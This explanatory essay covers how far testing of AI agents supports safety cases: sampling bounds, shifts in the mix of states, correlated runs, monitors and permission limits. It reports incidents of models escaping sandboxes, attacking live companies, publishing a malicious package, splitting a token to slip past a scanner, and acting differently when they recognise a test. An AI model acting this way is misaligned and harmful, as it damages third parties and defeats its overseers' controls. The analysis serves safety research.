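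Suppose a supplier has recently changed banks and both account numbers are still on file. If this happens once in 1,000 runs, the probability that none of the 300 test runs includes it is 0.999^300, or about 0.74. If the agent always chooses the old account, the company should expect about 1,000 wrong payments in a million deployed runs, even though the agent most likely passed its test. This doesn't contradict the bound, because a failure rate of 0.1 percent is well below 1 percent.

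| The state occurs once in | Chance that 300 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of including it | Expected in a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs | 0.05 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 runs | 0.74 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 runs | 0.97 | 29,956 | 100 |

A tester who has thought of a rare state can set it up. If 300 runs with both account numbers on file produce no failures, the failure rate in that state is at most about 1 percent, and the company should expect no more than about 10 wrong payments from it in a million runs. The calculation is most worrying for states that nobody has thought of, because testers cannot set them up.

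### When the mix of states changes

The second premise can be partly true. Sort the states into kinds, and let q_i be the share of test runs in states of kind i, r_i the share of deployed runs, and f_i the agent's failure rate in that kind of state. The overall failure rate is then Σ q_i f_i in the test and Σ r_i f_i in deployment. If no kind of state is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test, then

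Σ r_i f_i ≤ c Σ q_i f_i.

For example, if disputed invoices make up 2 percent of the test and 10 percent of deployment, and no other kind of state increases by a larger factor, then c is 5 and the bound rises from 1 percent to 5 percent. If a kind of state occurs in deployment but never in the test, no value of c is large enough, and the test gives no bound on failures in those states.

Richard and colleagues accept that, in general, testers don't have to test every state, because many states differ only in ways that don't matter, such as the invoice number. Established methods require testers to limit the possibilities well enough for a sample to represent the whole, not to list every behaviour. But testers have to know which differences matter. Before the Windows deletion, two copies of the project folder could have looked the same even if only one contained junctions.

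The failure rates f_i can also change. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps memories between runs may behave differently from one week to the next without any declared change to the system. The length of a test also matters. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic has criticized single-prompt tests because they may miss behaviour that appears only as a conversation develops.

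OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work for very long periods. The model was told to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it instead followed the experiment's public instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, found one, and posted the results publicly. A test that stopped each run after half an hour would have missed this breach.

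### Runs that share an environment

The bound of 1 percent also assumes independent runs. Suppose the testers make ten copies of the accounts system, each with different settings, and run the agent 30 times in each. If the settings alone decide whether the agent fails, all 30 runs in a copy end the same way. The test then provides ten independent observations instead of 300, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26 percent.

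Runs in the same copy are usually only partly alike. A common approximation divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each copy and ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same copy. If ρ is 0.1, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the bound is about 4 percent. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend repeating each task and reporting measures such as pass^k, but repeating tasks in these ten copies gives no information about an eleventh with different settings.

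Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs ended in a breach, or about 1 in 23,500. Four of the six came from the same exercise and affected the same organization, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the chance of another breach. Another run of the faulty exercise would probably have been much more likely than average to end in a breach, and a run on a properly isolated machine much less likely.

### Commands that reached a live target

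All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into another machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the exercises.

In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online, and attacked it in four runs. It obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

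In another exercise, the setup instructions for employees of a made-up company included installing a Python package that didn't exist. Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public index that Python users install software from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the remaining incident, an internal research model couldn't reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others, and broke into one company's application.

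Guessing a weak password or copying a database is correct in a simulation but is a break-in if the target is live, so the harm depends on both the action and the state. A test that records only the agent's commands can't distinguish the two cases. A list of permitted commands wouldn't have prevented the damage unless it also restricted their targets.

Anthropic, which has an interest in how the incidents are seen, describes them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as people intend. The configuration error explains how the commands reached real systems. But Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in all four runs that the system was real, and never stopped because of it.

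### When the agent recognizes a test

The state can also affect which action the agent chooses. The model's input may contain clues that the agent is being tested, such as an implausible customer name or a tool that responds oddly. If the agent behaves well only when it sees such clues, all 300 clean runs may depend on clues that are absent in deployment.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, in one study, models that often reasoned about the test obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. People often assume the opposite, that models behave better when they know they are being tested. OpenAI suggests that the gap depends partly on what a model takes the test to be measuring. For example, a model might treat a warning as an artificial obstacle that it is supposed to get past. Models that scored better in the test still tended to behave better in real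 use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though its failure rates didn't match those in real use.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognize the real organizations that vouched for the security of its connections and because the date was in 2026. Models are used after their training data ends, so a similar mistake could happen during ordinary work.

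One response is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI warns that this work never ends, because a newer model may easily recognize an environment that seemed real to its predecessor. Realism also adds a risk, because an agent that can't tell live systems from tests has less reason to hold back when it reaches a live system by mistake. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had clearly listed the systems that were in scope. A harness that blocked every other address would not have depended on Claude's judgement.

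### What the main safeguards can support

Developers have several ways to strengthen the argument from tests to deployment. Each supports a different claim in a safety case.

| Response | Claim it can support | What the claim assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting states | Failures are rarer than a stated rate | Deployment has a similar mix of states |
| Searching for bad states | A stated amount of searching found no serious failure | The searcher can find the failures that matter |
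| Rerunning recorded contexts | Known failures no longer occur, or a safeguard stops them | The reconstruction is close to the original |
| Proof | A stated limit holds in every state of a model | The real system behaves like the model |
| Restricted permissions | Some effects are out of the agent's reach | The restriction works and has no way around it |
| Monitoring | Somebody or something will stop certain failures in time | The monitor recognizes them before the damage is done |

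If testers draw starting states at random from the company's real accounts, they can estimate the failure rate across those accounts. A deliberate search for bad states is better at finding rare failures, but it can't give a rate, because the searcher chose the states for being difficult. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models trying to escape from its training systems, reach the live internet, or contact agents they should be isolated from. Models used in such a search may overlook the same problems as the model being tested. Testers could measure how well the search works by planting known faults and counting how many it finds.

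OpenAI paused the long-running model after the GitHub incident and others like it, and added new safeguards. It then rebuilt a small set of the internal environments where the model had misbehaved and ran it there again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

This is good evidence about the types of failure that had already happened. It can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose environments where something had gone wrong. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always attempt the same action again, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. Reruns without the safeguard could serve as a control, like the placebo in Canale and Soulis's tests of repairs.

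The severity of a missed action also depends on the state. In one case, when every shell command was hanging, the model ran `kill -9 -1`, which would have stopped every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out and had no effect. If it had worked, it would have done little harm on a disposable machine, but it could have ended a colleague's week-long calculation on a shared one.

A proof can cover states that nobody has tested. Suppose the harness refuses any payment that would bring the day's total above $1,000. The total starts at zero and changes only when the harness allows a payment, so it can never exceed $1,000. This holds for any requests the model sends, whether or not the model detects that it is being tested.

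The proof assumes that the harness handles one request at a time and that every payment goes through it. If two requests for $400 arrive together when the day's total is $600, the harness may check both against that total and allow both, bringing the day's total to $1,400. If the agent finds a payment key in an unrelated file, as the PocketOS agent found a Railway token, it can pay without going through the harness. Similarly, a proof that Claude couldn't reach real companies would have failed in practice if it had assumed that the machines were offline.

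A limit is also useful only if it covers the harm in question. An agent that can spend at most $1,000 a day can still pay the wrong supplier every time. Richard and colleagues say that a safety case might still support narrower claims if the methods mature, including claims about constraints that software enforces while the agent runs.

If an agent doesn't have permission to access the payroll database, testers don't need to foresee the state in which it would try to delete the database. They do need to test the restriction itself. Anthropic acknowledges that it would have helped to check every route to the internet before the exercises began, and OpenAI's model found a gap in its sandbox within an hour. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, on virtual machines behind a network barrier, but it no longer relies on isolation alone. Permissions also can't remove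 a risk that is part of the agent's task, because an agent that pays invoices has to be able to send money.

A monitor observes the deployed system, so it can respond to states that no test included. It has to follow whole trajectories as well as single actions. In another of OpenAI's examples, a scanner blocked the long-running model from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, so the scanner never detected the complete token.

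The monitor must also be tested. According to Business Standard, OpenAI has tried its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to disable them. If a monitor catches all of 30 recorded incidents, the same formula as before gives an upper bound of about 10 percent on the share it misses. With an agent failure rate of at most 1 percent, up to about 1,000 failures could go uncaught in a million runs. This calculation also assumes that future failures resemble the recorded ones, but the monitor may well miss failures in states the testers did not anticipate.

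The response also has to be fast enough. At OpenAI, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is false before the flagged process stops, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A stop after 30 minutes might have shortened the hour that the malicious package spent on PyPI, but it would have been too late for the Windows deletion, which took 103 seconds. An action that takes effect at once and can't be undone has to be checked before it runs, as in pre-execution validation.

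### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" for this documentation. It doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

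The guidelines cover most of the responses described above, except proof. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would track how often a model recognizes tests and set thresholds that block further progress. They would attack their own sandboxes and any service the model might interact with during training, and store transcripts where nobody can alter them. A live monitor could pause a run automatically.

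The guidelines apply only to training, not to internal or external deployment. A safety case for training can rely heavily on isolation, because a model in training doesn't need access to real customers or bank accounts. The company with the invoice agent can't use that part of the argument. OpenAI draws a similar distinction in its November account, relying most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and other controls as models gain access to real systems.

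In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is the reliance on listing risks. This seems a fair objection to any safety case built that way, because a list can include only the risks somebody thought of, just as a STRIPS operator's preconditions include only the conditions somebody thought of. He also wants developers to count an attempted breach as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would also help with the statistics, because attempts are more common than successful breaches, so a small test is more likely to include an attempt.

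### A narrower claim

The company's safety case could replace the claim that its agent "will behave acceptably in deployment" with three narrower ones: the agent can pay at most $1,000 a day, it can pay only accounts on an approved list, and no more than 1 percent of its payments will go to the wrong supplier on that list. The first two claims depend on the harness, the credentials, and tests of both. Only the third depends on the 300 runs. A payment to the wrong supplier costs at most $1,000, which the company has a fair chance of recovering from a supplier it already knows.

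The third claim still depends on the mix of invoices, and all three can become false if somebody changes the model, the harness or the payment service. Richard and colleagues suggest defining the conditions under which evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the invoice agent, the approval could lapse after any such change, or when disputed invoices become more common than in the test. A named person in the accounts department would then have to decide whether to stop the agent or test it again.
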